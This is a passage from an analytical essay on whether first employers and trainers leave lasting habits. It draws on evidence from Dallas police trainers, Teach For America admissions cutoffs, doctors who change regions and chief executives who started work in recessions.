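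Liu and colleagues corrected for this by weighting. They estimated how likely each scientist was to join a patenting adviser, given what they knew about the scientist, then gave more weight to those who had joined the kind of adviser they were less likely to join. In the imaginary example, the 20 medical scientists who joined advisers without patents would each count five times (1 divided by 0.2), and the 80 who joined patenting advisers would each count 1.25 times, so each group would stand for 100 medical scientists. After the same correction in the abstract field, the patenting rate would be 25% with either kind of adviser, and the false effect would disappear. In the real data, the link between advisers' and trainees' patenting remained after weighting.

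Weighting can only correct for what researchers have measured, so Liu and colleagues also used an instrumental variable, meaning a circumstance that affects later patenting only by affecting which adviser a scientist gets. This analysis also supported the conclusion that advisers influence their trainees. Such circumstances are hard to find. For example, a scientist who moves to Boston for family reasons is more likely to meet a patenting adviser there, but will also meet investors and people from biotechnology firms, who may themselves encourage patenting.

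It would be useful to compare advisers who were already patenting while the young scientist worked with them with advisers who began only after the scientist had left. The later patenters may already have been interested in commercial work, or have worked on topics that would later prove valuable, but their trainees could not have watched them patent anything. If trainees resembled their advisers only because similar people work together, an adviser's later patenting should predict a trainee's patenting about as well as earlier patenting does. If trainees learned by watching, it should predict it less well. Liu and colleagues concluded from their combined statistical and qualitative evidence that young scientists do take on their advisers' orientation towards commercial science.

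The Dallas study is less vulnerable to selection, but the adviser study followed scientists beyond their training into their professional work, so it gives more evidence about whether a habit lasts once people leave the person who taught them. It does not show whether those scientists passed the habit on to the people they trained.

### What survives a second generation

In the 2023 version of the Dallas study, a difference of 138% between trainers became a difference of 12% between their recruits, so about 9% of the difference (12/138) was passed on. If those recruits became trainers and had the same influence, their own recruits would differ by roughly 1%.

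The final version makes this calculation more direct because Adger and colleagues also report the result in the same units for trainers and recruits. Transmission was 10.7% on similar calls, with a margin of error from about 3% to 19%, and 14.1% without the adjustment for calls. Two steps would therefore leave between 1% and 2% of the original difference, which is slightly more than the 2023 figures imply but still very little. Transmission of technical know-how from disk-drive makers to their spin-offs was similar, at 11% to 15%.

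The calculation assumes that influence is linear, so a trainer twice as far from the average has twice the effect. But recruits might ignore small differences between trainers, or reject a trainer whose behaviour strikes them as extreme.

It also follows only one of the people who train a recruit. Leaving out the other two field trainers matters less, because they had no detectable influence, but recruits also learn from academy instructors, partners and sergeants. The first trainer's influence may also have faded by the time recruits become trainers themselves, usually after at least three years.

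Measurement errors probably make transmission look too low. When Adger and colleagues used the trainers' raw records, without correcting for chance variation in the number of incidents, the estimate fell from 10.7% to 9.4%. The correction cannot account for wrongly identified trainers, or for trainers whose habits had changed since the earlier calls. Even if true transmission were twice as high, at about 21%, less than 5% would remain after two steps.

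These figures suggest that replacing forceful trainers would reduce the use of force only slightly more in the long run than at first. Adger and colleagues estimated in 2023 that replacing the most forceful tenth of trainers with the least forceful tenth would reduce the department's use of force by 5%. They added that the long-run effect could be large, because the gentler recruits would later become trainers. With transmission of 10.7%, however, all later generations together would add only about 12% to the first effect, bringing the reduction to 5.6%. For a much larger effect, something else would have to reinforce the change.

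### When most trainers share the norm

Reinforcement most likely comes from other people with the same norm. Suppose that an average department uses force at a rate of 100 on an invented scale, that one trainer has a rate of 238, and that recruits take 10.7% of their behaviour from their first trainer and the rest from the department's average. This trainer's recruits will have a rate of about 115, and the recruits they later train will have a rate of about 102, so the norm will have nearly vanished.

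Now suppose that four in five trainers are forceful, with a rate of 238, and the rest are gentle, with a rate of 100, so the average is about 210. Recruits with a forceful trainer will end up at about 213, and those with a gentle one at about 199. The average for all recruits is still about 210 and will stay there in the next generation, so the department keeps its norm indefinitely even though each trainer's personal influence is as weak as before.

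This second case assumes that recruits take everything else from their colleagues. If half of their behaviour came from outside the department, for example from the law and public opinion, and this pulled them towards 100, the excess would halve each time, from 110 to 55 and then to 28. A shared norm would then fade too, but much more slowly than the habits of one unusual trainer.

The Dallas data cannot show which of these is closest to the truth. Adger and colleagues compared recruits within the same division and year, so a norm shared by all the trainers in a division would affect every recruit in the comparison and cancel out. Their estimate measures how much a trainer's individual habits persist in recruits, and it could be low even in a department whose shared habits last for decades.

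A single alumnus in a new firm whose other staff come from many places is like the lone forceful trainer, except that an alumnus who founded the firm can also make rules for everyone else. When former colleagues make up most of a firm's early staff, newcomers meet the same expectations from nearly everyone, and the norm is more likely to last.

### From one trainer to a whole employer

Law Officer's *Officers Use of Force in NYPD Precincts Tracks Who Is in Command* (2026) reports a November 2026 study in which differences between commanders explained 6.8% to 13.7% of the variance in the use of force in New York precincts. Current superiors therefore seem to matter as well as early trainers, unless the department tends to send certain commanders to certain kinds of precinct.

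The share of variance linked to commanders includes every way in which they differ, while transmission concerns how far one particular habit passes from one person to another. Adger and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier study of Dallas recruits. In that study, Getty and colleagues linked 26.5% of the variation in later complaints to the recruits' trainers, but did not test whether trainers with many complaints produced recruits with many complaints.

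The Dallas recruits also stayed in the department that had trained them, under the same rules and often beside people with the same training. To learn whether a habit outlasts such surroundings, researchers need to study people who leave them, such as doctors who train in one place and practise in another. Measuring the influence of a whole programme requires comparing its participants with similar people who never joined. Teach For America's admissions cutoff makes that comparison possible.

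Military training abroad is one case where people did take what they learned into a different organization. The School of the Americas, a US facility, trained close to 2,000 Latin American military personnel a year for four decades, and they then returned to their own countries' forces. In *Soft Training, Hard Repression*, Romero and Martin used nearly random variation in where commanders with this training served. They found that these commanders weakened democratic institutions and carried out more operations against civilians, including forced disappearances, without doing better against armed groups. The school's declassified manuals contained no explicit instruction to target civilians, but Romero and Martin thought the manuals blurred doctrinal boundaries. Unlike the first managers to return from NUMMI, the commanders had authority over their units.

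## Teach For America: alumni careers and changed beliefs

Teach For America (TFA) is an American nonprofit that recruits high-achieving university graduates to teach for two years in schools in poor communities. Wendy Kopp proposed it in her Princeton undergraduate thesis, and the first teachers started in 1990. Recruits get about five weeks of summer training, then take charge of a class. Most grew up in very different circumstances from their pupils. *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes* (Dobbie and Fryer, 2015) puts the average income of recruits' parents at $118,000, more than twice the national median, while about 80% of the pupils qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches.

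The programme also aims to shape future leaders. Kopp thought that having them spend their first two working years in these classrooms would "change the consciousness of the country", as she put it in ProPublica's *How Teach for America Evolved Into an Arm of the Charter School Movement*.

TFA meets most of Higgins's conditions for a strong imprint, since it hires many young people at once and gives them similar, demanding jobs. But it accepts only roughly 12% of applicants (Conn, Lovison and Mo, *How Teach for America Affects Beliefs About Education*, 2020), so its alumni might have had notable careers anyway. Unlike Baxter or Fairchild, TFA kept records of the people it turned down, so researchers could compare them with those it admitted.

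### Alumni among founders and managers

In *Creating a Corps of Change Agents*, Higgins, Hess and colleagues (2011) looked for the employers that had produced the most leaders of new education organizations, much as Higgins had done for biotechnology. They listed 49 nationally prominent organizations founded after 1989, using a survey of 14 experts, a group of philanthropies that funded education start-ups, and a search of publications. Many of the 49 ran charter schools, which are publicly funded but privately managed. Higgins and colleagues then collected the work histories of 71 founders and 320 senior managers.

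TFA alumni were among the founders of seven of the organizations. The next most common backgrounds, including the Chicago public schools, the consulting firm McKinsey and the federal service programme AmeriCorps, each appeared among the founders of only two. Fourteen organizations had at least one senior manager who had been a TFA teacher or employee, compared with ten for New York City's public schools and nine for the charter school network KIPP. The TFA and KIPP figures overlap, because two TFA alumni founded KIPP and it recruited many of its teachers from TFA.

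Higgins and colleagues argued that TFA had produced an impressive number of founders for its size. It had about 20,000 alumni, while Chicago's schools employed about 41,000 people and AmeriCorps had some 500,000 alumni. TFA had been a quarter as large ten years earlier, so many of its alumni had had little time to found anything. The rate is 3.5 organizations per 10,000 alumni for TFA and 0.04 for AmeriCorps. But the White House Fellows programme, with two organizations and about 600 alumni, has a rate of 33. Two organizations are too few to show that the fellowship is better at producing founders, but they make TFA's lead look less remarkable.

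AmeriCorps and McKinsey are also rather easy comparisons for TFA, since most of their people never intended to work in education. Comparing TFA's alumni with other ambitious graduates who became teachers would be more informative. The way Higgins and colleagues built their list may also have favored TFA. If the philanthropies that funded new education organizations already knew and trusted TFA, they would have been more likely to support its alumni.

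Higgins and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the result came from the experience of TFA, its selection of recruits or its relationships with other institutions. TFA looks for people who have led others, so it selects for the quality that the count later measures. It also gives alumni introductions to established entrepreneurs and tools for raising money, which could turn a former teacher into a founder without changing how that person thinks.

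### The admissions cutoff

In 2007 TFA began giving each applicant who reached the final interview a single score, meant to predict how well they would teach. It nearly always accepted people with very high scores and rejected those with very low ones, and it reviewed borderline applications a second time. The chance of an offer rose sharply at a certain score. Neither applicants nor interviewers knew where this cutoff would fall, so they could not manipulate a score to land just above it.

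This makes a regression discontinuity possible. Many more applicants just above the cutoff go on to teach than those just below it. The same comparison could work for any selective programme that scores its applicants, including those that train AI safety researchers.

The cutoff did not settle every case, because TFA accepted some people below it and some people above it turned down their offers. In Conn and colleagues' data, participation jumped by 30 percentage points at the cutoff. Imagine 100 applicants just above it and 100 just below, with 30 more teachers in the first group. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 100, the first group's average support for some policy is 3.6 points lower. That is a total difference of 360 points. If it comes entirely from the 30 extra teachers, teaching lowered their support by 12 points each on average. In general,

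effect of taking part = difference in average answers at the cutoff / difference in participation at the cutoff

which here is 3.6/0.30, or 12.

Dividing by 0.30 also multiplies any error by more than three. If alumni who loved the programme were more willing to answer the survey, and this shifted the average just above the cutoff by one point, the estimated effect would be wrong by 3.3 points. The result also describes only people whose participation depended on which side of the cutoff they fell on. An outstanding candidate whom TFA would have accepted in any year might have reacted differently.

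The calculation assumes that getting an offer does not change people's beliefs unless they go on to teach. Conn and colleagues tested this by estimating the effect of admission instead of participation, and found smaller effects. This is weak support, because offers jump by more than participation at the cutoff, so the same difference in answers is divided by a larger number and the estimated effect shrinks whatever the cause. They also compared admitted applicants who joined with those who declined, and found differences on 15 of 19 questions. That comparison is more informative, but applicants chose whether to join, so selection could explain some of the differences.

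### Changes in beliefs, jobs and voting

Dobbie and Fryer surveyed people who had applied to Teach For America's 2007 intake, a year or two after those admitted had finished teaching. About 40% of alumni and 27% of the other applicants responded, about 2,300 people in all. Applicants just above the admission cutoff were 36 percentage points more likely to take part in the program than those just below it. Taking part made people 35.5 points more likely to firmly believe that the achievement gap between richer and poorer pupils is solvable, and 38 points more likely to name teachers as the main influence on how well students do.

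Some of these estimates are too large to take literally. Dobbie and Fryer estimated that taking part made people 65 percentage points more likely to strongly reject the idea that teachers can do little for their students. But 53% of respondents below the cutoff already strongly rejected it, so adding 65 points would give 118%. The people whose participation depended on the cutoff may have started well below 53%, but the estimate is probably also too high.

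*When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others* (Mo and Conn, 2018) had a much larger sample. Mo and Conn invited 91,752 people who had reached the final round for the 2007 to 2013 intakes, of whom 27% started the survey and 21% finished it. Participation in Teach For America jumped by 25 percentage points at the cutoff. On scales from 0 to 100, taking part in the program moved people about 7 points towards the view that poverty comes from an unfair society rather than laziness, and lowered their support for the American political system by about 10 points. It also reduced racial resentment by almost 13 points, measured with questions such as whether black Americans would be as well off as white Americans if they tried harder.

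Conn and colleagues used the same survey as Mo and Conn to study opinions about education, so their results do not independently confirm Mo and Conn's. They found that taking part in Teach For America raised agreement that all children can get an excellent education by 11 points. This is closer to the 35.5 points in Dobbie and Fryer's study than it seems, because the two scales differ. Dobbie and Fryer counted the share of people who gave the most favourable answer, while Conn and colleagues averaged answers on a scale of five options spaced 25 points apart. If 35.5% of people moved from "agree" to "strongly agree" on that scale, the average would rise by only about 9 points.

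Low response rates weaken all three studies. The researchers found no clear jump in responses at the cutoff, and respondents on either side had similar backgrounds, although those just above it in Dobbie and Fryer's study had somewhat lower university grades. Even so, people who replied may still have held different opinions from those who did not.

The results also depend on how close to the cutoff applicants must score to be included. According to Mo and Conn's online appendix, doubling the range of scores cut the estimated fall in support for the political system from 10.4 points to 5.0, but slightly increased the estimated change in views about whether poor families value education. In *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design*, Stommes, Aronow and Sävje (2021) examined cutoff studies published in leading political science journals from 2009 to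 2018 and found that results tended to bunch just above the usual threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that many published effects are exaggerated. Some of Mo and Conn's results are close to that threshold, but ten of their 26 would pass a much stricter test designed for studies with many outcomes. The direction of the changes is therefore fairly secure, but their true size may be smaller than estimated.

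The changes seem to last. Mo and Conn's respondents had finished teaching between six months and seven years earlier, and the effects showed no strong sign of fading. Dobbie and Fryer found similar effects among people who applied between 2003 and 2006. At that time, TFA admitted applicants who reached one of six combinations of minimum scores, and Dobbie and Fryer relied on this rule because there was no single cutoff score.

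Survey answers may differ from what people do, and alumni may want to give answers that reflect well on TFA. Mo, Holbein and Elder (2022), in *Civilian national service programs can powerfully increase youth voter turnout*, avoided part of this problem by matching applicants to official voting records. Before applying, people on either side of the cutoff had voted at the same rate. Two or more years later, turnout was 5.7 to 8.6 percentage points higher just above the cutoff. This implies an increase of 30 to 42 points among those who took part, which is very large even for a two-year programme.

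By contrast, an earlier comparison by Doug McAdam and Cynthia Brandt found that TFA's graduates voted less than people who declined a place or dropped out. Their study covered earlier recruits, so the programme's effect may have changed since then. People who turned down an offer may also have had other plans that made them more politically active, the kind of difference that the cutoff removes.

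The change in careers helps explain the alumni count. Dobbie and Fryer found that taking part in TFA made people 43 percentage points more likely to work in education after their two years. About 24% of respondents who had not taken part worked in education. If taking part raised that to 67%, nearly three times as many people would be in a position to found an education organization. TFA could therefore produce many more founders in education by keeping able people in the field, even if it taught them nothing about leadership. This assumes that the people it kept were as likely to become founders as those who would have worked in education anyway.

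### Founders of charter schools and the average alumnus

TFA alumni founded several of the best-known charter school networks, including YES Prep, IDEA and KIPP, which had 99 schools by 2011. Yet Conn and colleagues found that taking part in TFA lowered support for expanding high-quality charter schools, the opposite of what we might expect if founders carry their beliefs from one organization to the next. Participants' average support was 54 out of 100, compared with an estimated 66 for similar people who had not taken part. Taking part also lowered support for vouchers, which help low-income families pay for private schools, by 11 points. It made no detectable difference to views on strengthening teachers' unions or linking pay to pupils' results.

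Conn and colleagues describe participants as 12 percentage points "less likely to support" charter expansion, but the figure is a difference in average agreement, equal to about half a step on the five-step scale. Participants had become less enthusiastic but still leaned slightly in favour on average, with a score just above the neutral point of 50.

The founders and the survey respondents mostly belonged to different generations. KIPP's founders joined TFA in its first years, when charter schools were only just appearing, while the survey covered people who applied from 2007 onwards. By then the debate about charter schools was more heated, and some recruits had taught in one. ProPublica reported that TFA placed 13% of its teachers in charter schools in 2008 and almost 40% in 2018. It is plausible that early recruits saw charter schools as a promising experiment and that later ones had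 seen their faults. But the cutoff did not exist in the 1990s, so the studies cannot show how TFA affected the beliefs of KIPP's founders.

The founders may also have been unlike the people near the cutoff. TFA selects for leadership, and someone who starts a school network at 25 might well have scored far above it. Two years in a struggling school could convince such a person to build a better one, while a more typical recruit could come away believing that the problems lie mostly outside schools. Marc Sternberg, a former TFA teacher who later directed school funding at the Walton Family Foundation, told ProPublica that an entrepreneur who enters a dysfunctional school wants to do something about it. If many of the founders felt this way, they were reacting against the schools that employed them, much as Andy Grove reacted against Fairchild.

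Founders are also too rare to affect the average much. If one in every 1,000 alumni founded a charter school, and all of these founders gave charter expansion the highest possible score when they would otherwise have given it the lowest, the alumni average would rise by only 0.1 points. TFA could therefore produce more charter school founders while making most of its alumni less keen on charter schools.

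Selection alone could explain the contrast, even if TFA had no effect on the founders. Some recruits probably arrived with an interest in starting schools and used TFA to gain classroom experience, contacts and credibility. The cutoff studies remove this kind of selection from the estimates of average beliefs, but no one has used the cutoff to study who founds schools. That would be difficult because few applicants near the cutoff become founders.

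The charter result shows that an employer can change its staff's beliefs without making them think like its most famous alumni. Someone who studied only KIPP and YES Prep would have gotten the direction of the average change wrong.

### The organization or the classroom

The cutoff comparison measures the combined effect of joining TFA and teaching poor children for two years. Dobbie and Fryer pointed out that anyone who becomes a teacher might change in the same way. They could still measure the effect of taking part in TFA, because most applicants would not have taught without it, but that effect may not be an imprint of TFA as an organization.

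Mo and Conn had some evidence on this from recruits who answered the survey between October and December of their first year. These recruits had completed the summer training but had spent less than three months in the classroom. None of the 26 effects was statistically significant, and 24 were close to zero or ran in the opposite direction to the later results. If TFA's initial training had changed the recruits' beliefs, the change should already have been visible. However, the sample was small, and TFA continues to train and support its teachers throughout the two years.

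Differences between regions also suggest that pupils influenced teachers' beliefs. In regions where most pupils were black, taking part made people 19 points more likely to say they felt particularly close to black people, compared with about 1 point elsewhere. Where most pupils were Hispanic, closeness to Hispanic people rose by nearly 15 points, compared with 2.5 points elsewhere. General training from a national organization would not produce this pattern. However, recruits can state which regions they prefer, so some who went to Mississippi or the Rio Grande Valley may have been more open to this change from the start.

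In Will (2019), *Here's What Teach For America Alumni Believe About Charters, Vouchers*, Mo said that teachers talked in interviews mostly about children and much less about TFA's coaches. The charter result gives her view some indirect support. Several of TFA's largest donors strongly supported charter schools, so if recruits had absorbed the donors' opinions, their own support for charters should have risen, but it did not. Mo added that the study could not establish whether people who became teachers by another route would have changed as much.

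Dobbie and Fryer were less ready to dismiss the organization's influence, noting that TFA promotes its message at summits, conferences and training sessions. Recruits also spend two years among other recruits, and may encourage one another to interpret what they see in similar ways. A fair test of that influence would compare TFA teachers with similar graduates who taught in the same schools through a different programme. Mo and Conn came close to this by limiting the comparison group to people who had worked in education, law or nonprofits, and their results barely changed. But many of these people may never have taught in poor schools, and they had chosen their jobs after TFA turned them down or they declined its offer.

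### Critics and alumni in office

Critics have objected to TFA since its early years. In 1994, the education scholar Linda Darling-Hammond wrote that its approach would leave "a trail of failure" (cited in Baxendale, 2020, *Teach for America as Institutional Subversive*). Critics still argue that TFA's teachers are barely trained and leave too soon. ProPublica cited research in which about half of all new teachers taught for more than five years, but only a quarter of TFA's did. TFA intends many of its teachers to move on, which is one reason critics now worry as much about what alumni do afterwards as about their time in the classroom.

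Baxendale argued that Teach For America (TFA) alumni changed American schooling from within by founding charter networks, creating new routes into teaching and taking public office. Arne Duncan, education secretary under President Obama, appointed many alumni to senior posts in his department. The number of charter schools in Tennessee doubled while Kevin Huffman, a TFA alumnus, was education commissioner. But as with the presidents of liberal arts colleges, the people who appointed Huffman may already have wanted the change.

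Donors also influence TFA. ProPublica obtained documents about a 2013 grant from the Walton Family Foundation, which paid TFA $4,000 for each teacher it placed in a traditional public school and $6,000 for each one in a charter school. TFA replied that no funder supplied more than 5% of its budget and that local needs determined where teachers went. The foundation said its later grants paid the same for both kinds of school. The education writer Alexander Russo criticized the investigation in *How ProPublica’s investigation of Teach For America fell flat*.

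Alumni disagree about charter schools, and some oppose them. Alex Caputo-Pearl, who joined TFA in 1990, became president of the Los Angeles teachers' union and accused TFA of helping to privatize public schools. Mo and Conn found no significant effect of TFA participation on whether people had run for office, but so few people run that a survey could easily miss an effect.

In 2017 two TFA alumni competed for a seat on the Los Angeles school board. Nick Melvoin supported charter schools, and Steve Zimmer, the board's president, had the union's backing. Leadership for Educational Equity, a group that Kopp set up to help alumni gain public office, gave money to both. Some of its directors and their relatives gave another $5,400 to Melvoin and nothing to Zimmer. Melvoin won, though these sums were small for an election campaign and may not have affected the result. But if donors regularly favour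 one side, the alumni who reach office will be more supportive of charter schools than alumni in general, regardless of what they learned at TFA.

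## How long a first job's influence lasts: people who change workplace

The Dallas recruits with forceful trainers still used more force two and a half years later, but they had never left the department that trained them. People who change workplace are more informative, because their first and current workplaces may influence them in different ways.

Suppose that hospital A performs a certain procedure on 50% of its heart patients and hospital B on 30%. If doctors who move from A to B then perform it on 34% of their patients, they have kept a fifth of the old difference:

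share kept = (newcomers' rate − local rate) / (old workplace's rate − local rate) = (34 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.2

A share of 1 would mean that the move had changed nothing, and a share of 0 that the newcomers had become like everyone else at B. Studying movers can show how much depends on the person and how much on the workplace. But people often choose where they move, and they may have had the traits they bring with them before they took their previous job, so attributing those traits to the former employer takes further evidence.

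Much of the best data on movers is about American doctors. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65, keeps records of what doctors order for their patients, which varies widely by region. Molitor (2016), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, reports that Medicare spent $13,596 per person in the Miami region in 2012 and $7,998 in the Minneapolis region, after adjustment for age, sex, race and prices.

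### Doctors after residency

After medical school, American doctors spend several years in residency, working under supervision in a hospital. Candice Chen and colleagues examined whether doctors who trained in regions with high medical spending later spent more on care themselves. They used 2011 Medicare claims for 2,851 primary care doctors who finished residency between 1992 and 2010 and together treated almost 492,000 Medicare patients.

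Doctors in their first seven years of practice spent 29% more per patient, or $2,434 a year, if they had trained in the highest-spending regions rather than the lowest-spending ones, according to George Washington University's *Doctors Trained in Higher Expenditure Regions Continue to Spend More* (2014). The gap was smaller among more experienced doctors and no longer statistically significant among those 16 to 19 years out of residency. Across all the doctors, it was about 7%, or $522 per patient, after adjustment for differences between patients, doctors and communities.

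Many of these doctors worked in surroundings similar to those where they had trained. The American Medical Association's *Residency location affects physicians' spending patterns* reports that nearly 70% of those who trained in high-cost regions also practised in a high-cost region, and more than half of those who trained in low-cost regions practised in a low-cost one. The most useful comparison is between doctors who trained in different places but now work in the same kind of region. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, in high-spending regions, doctors who had trained in high-spending regions spent $1,926 more per patient than those who had trained in low-spending ones. The difference was $897 in average regions and zero in low-spending regions. The university's announcement that doctors keep their expensive habits even when they move somewhere cheaper is therefore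 only partly right.

The fading is also less certain than it looks. All the claims came from one year, so Chen and colleagues compared older doctors with younger ones and did not track whether individual doctors became less expensive over time. The doctors with 16 to 19 years of practice had trained in the early 1990s, when residency may have differed less from region to region. Expensive doctors may also have left this kind of work.

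Van Parys (2016), in *Variation in Physician Practice Styles within and across Emergency Departments*, studied 3,201 doctors who treated minor injuries in Florida's emergency departments between 2005 and 2011. Patients there cannot choose their doctor. Doctors with less than two years of experience spent 4.5% more per visit than those with more than six years. Van Parys attributed this difference to expensive doctors being more likely to leave emergency work. For example, if half of 100 new doctors spend $120 per visit and half spend $100, the average is $110. If half of the expensive ones then leave, the average falls to about $107, even though no remaining doctor spends less.

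Measuring the same people twice avoids this problem. In *Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists*, Weng, Van Parys and colleagues (2020) used two exams that internists (specialists in adult medicine) took, the first in 2002, at the end of residency, and the second between 2011 and 2015. They picked out the questions on which the correct answer was the least intensive option, such as watching and waiting. They then compared 2,714 doctors who had moved to a new region after residency, adjusting for how well each had done on such questions in 2002.

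Movers who practised in the most intensive regions, where patients near the end of life saw doctors most often, scored 0.22 standard deviations lower on the relevant exam questions than movers in the least intensive regions, the difference between the 44th and the 53rd percentile. The gap was 0.18 after further adjustment for the doctors' backgrounds and type of practice. A typical exam had only 16 of these questions, and one standard deviation is about 13% of them, so 0.22 is roughly half a question. The effect on any one doctor is small, and the exam measures judgement on paper, not how doctors treat patients.

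Among 1,146 doctors who had stayed in the region where they trained, scores did not vary with the region's intensity after adjusting for their 2002 scores. Weng and colleagues suggest that a constant environment had reinforced what these doctors already did. The contrast with the movers gives some support to the idea that a new workplace gradually replaces the influence of the old one, but less than it seems to. The margin of error for the doctors who stayed was 0.15 in either direction, so their scores may also have differed modestly between more and less intensive regions. Moving had also brought little change for many of the movers in the most intensive regions, since half of them had trained in regions of that kind and only 7% had come from the least intensive ones.

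Doctors in intensive regions also did worse on the exam as a whole, whether or not they had moved. They may have had less time to study. If so, the movers' lower scores on conservative care would partly reflect a general loss of knowledge. Doctors who chose to work in intensive regions may also have been different from the start.

### How quickly doctors adapt

Exams ten years apart cannot show when a change happened, but Molitor followed doctors' treatment decisions year by year. He used Medicare records for 19,945 cardiologists from 1998 to 2012, of whom 3,089 moved to another region. He measured how often they sent heart attack patients for cardiac catheterization within two days. In this procedure, a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart's arteries to find blockages. Early catheterization is a sign of an aggressive approach, while more cautious cardiologists start with drugs. On average,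 43% of patients had the procedure within two days, but the rate varied widely between regions.

After a move, a cardiologist's rate changed by about two-thirds of the difference between the old region and the new one:

change in the doctor's rate ≈ 0.66 × (new region's rate − old region's rate)

A cardiologist who moved from a region with a rate of 38% to one with a rate of 48% would be expected to raise her own rate by about 6.6 percentage points. Molitor found that the whole change came in the first year, with no further adaptation over the next eight. In a later summary, he put the change at 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points for each point of difference between the regions, depending on how he defined the surroundings.

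Selection does not seem to explain this. Before moving, cardiologists who later went to aggressive regions treated patients much like colleagues in the same region who later went to cautious ones. Equipment was not the main reason either, because the result barely changed when Molitor counted only hospitals that could perform the procedure.

Molitor also compared cardiologists who worked in the same hospital but had come from different regions. He found that they kept part of their old habits, equal to about 17% of the difference between their old region and their new hospital. He treats this as a minimum, because errors in measuring a doctor's surroundings would make the share look too small. The same errors would make the two-thirds estimate of adaptation too low, so the true share kept probably lies between 17% and about a third.

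The cardiologists changed at once and then stopped, which conflicts with a well-known theory of medical habits. Under this theory, doctors form their views in training and revise them as they see how local colleagues practise, so a newcomer should drift towards the local norm over several years. Molitor suggests that the team matters, because a doctor who moves immediately works with different emergency staff, who make the first diagnosis, and different technicians, who assist with the procedure. If so, the cardiologists may have changed what they did without changing their minds about what was best, and some might have gone back to their old ways if they had returned to their old hospital.

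Other doctors seem to adapt less. In *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization*, Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues (2024) studied about 75,000 doctors of all specialties who moved between 1998 and 2013. The amount of care they gave each patient shifted only 40% to 50% of the way towards the new region's average. Much of this change may have come from new patients, who could be sicker or want more treatment. Using a fuller model that separated the effects of patients, doctors and places, Badinski and colleagues found that place affected how many doctors a patient saw, but not how much care each doctor provided. If doctors had widely adopted local habits, place should have affected the care they provided. Cardiologists were an exception, as in Molitor's study, perhaps because their work depends so much on hospital facilities.

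Doctors can keep a personal style for years without having learned it in residency. Epstein and Nicholson (2009), in *The formation and evolution of physician treatment styles*, used records of every birth in Florida and New York over 15 years to study obstetricians' caesarean rates. The rates varied about twice as much between doctors in the same local market as between markets. But residency programmes explained no more than 4% of the variation between doctors, even among those who had just finished training. The obstetricians learned something from their colleagues, but not enough for their rates to converge over time.

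This is less at odds with Chen's 29% than it appears. If programmes explain 4% of the variance, the standard deviation between programmes is √0.04, or 0.2, times the standard deviation between doctors. Graduates of two programmes at opposite extremes, each 1.5 standard deviations from the average programme, would then differ on average by 3 × 0.2, or 0.6, of the standard deviation between doctors. A study that compares the extremes can therefore find a large gap even though where a doctor trained only weakly predicts how that doctor will practise. Most of an obstetrician's style must come from other sources, such as temperament, medical school or early cases that went badly.

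### Executives who started work in a recession

A doctor's training leads to a similar job, but a business career can go in many directions, so a first employer may matter because of the jobs it leads to. Schoar and Zuo (2011) studied this in *Shaped by Booms and Busts*, using the careers of 2,058 American chief executives. They compared those who entered the job market in a recession with others born in the same decade who entered in better times.

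People can delay their first job when work is scarce, and the best informed may be the most likely to do so. Schoar and Zuo therefore ignored actual starting dates and recorded whether the economy was in recession in the year each executive turned 24, the most common age for a first job. The measure is rough, because only about a fifth of the executives had started at exactly that age. But people don't choose their birth year, so this is close to a natural experiment.

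Chief executives who turned 24 in a recession were more likely to have started at a private company, and their first publicly traded employer had sales about 25% lower. They reached the top job about a year and a half sooner, but at firms about 20% smaller and for about 20% less pay. Managers took 22 years on average to become chief executives, so some effect of their first years of work lasted longer than any Chen and colleagues could detect among doctors.

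The first employer seems to account for much of this. When Schoar and Zuo adjusted for the kind of firm where each person started, the difference in the size of the firm they later led fell by half. This could happen even if the first job left no lasting habits. Someone who starts at a small firm meets people from other small firms and gains experience that such firms value, so each job at a small firm makes another more likely.

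Schoar and Zuo studied management style, which is closer to a habit. In a larger group of 4,152 chief executives, they compared people who had led the same company at different times. Those who had started their careers in a recession invested less in equipment and research, kept overheads lower and borrowed less. Their firms' sales grew more slowly, but the firms were about as profitable relative to their assets.

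Boards may have wanted this style and hired people who already had it. Schoar and Zuo acknowledge this, and do not claim to show what would happen if chief executives were assigned to companies at random. They did find that company policies had not clearly begun to change in the year before the new leader arrived, so the board's wishes alone did not bring the change about. *Recession CEOs Have an Edge* (Schoar and Zuo, 2016) reports that share prices rose when companies announced they were appointing such an executive. This suggests investors thought leaders of this kind were scarce, but they may also have been welcoming the board's decision to cut costs.

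Selection could also have happened earlier, if recessions discouraged certain people from going into management. Executives who started in recessions had similar degrees from similar universities to the others, and about as many of them started per year, which is some evidence against this. But these comparisons cannot detect differences in character, and the sample includes only people who became chief executives.

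### When old lessons stop being useful

In a 2014 study of two information technology consulting firms where the amount of client work rose and fell, Tilcsik found that consultants performed better when current conditions resembled those in which they had joined. Someone who joined in a lean period might have learned to make do with few resources, and someone who joined in a rich one to manage large projects and demanding clients.

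Tilcsik also found that consultants could pick up such lessons second-hand, from colleagues who had joined under other conditions. A recruit hired in a boom who sat beside someone hired in a slump could learn habits formed in the slump. This makes it harder to date an imprint by when a person joined. It also means that a habit can persist after the conditions that produced it have ended and the people who first learned it have left.

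Dokko, Wilk and Rothbard (2009), in *Unpacking Prior Experience*, studied people who had worked elsewhere before joining an insurance company's call centres. Those with more related experience had better job knowledge and skills, which improved their performance. But among people with equal knowledge and skills, those with more related experience performed worse. Dokko and colleagues attributed this to habits and assumptions from earlier employers that did not suit the new one. The disadvantage was smaller for people who adapted easily or fitted well with the new company's culture.

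Differences in learning speed are another possible explanation. If two recruits have the same skill, but one needed ten years to acquire it and the other needed two, the first is probably a slower learner and might do worse in a new job even without any bad habits. Comparing people of equal skill can therefore make experience look harmful. The finding that adaptable people suffered less fits both explanations, since quick learners may also be more adaptable. The finding about recruits' fit with the company's culture is somewhat stronger evidence for Dokko and colleagues' account, because cultural fit has less to do with how fast someone learns.

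Even on their account, the old employer had left its staff with both useful skills and habits that put them at a disadvantage. A manager who gets good results from an experienced hire can't conclude that the person brought no such habits along, because the skills may be outweighing them.

### Whether youth is special

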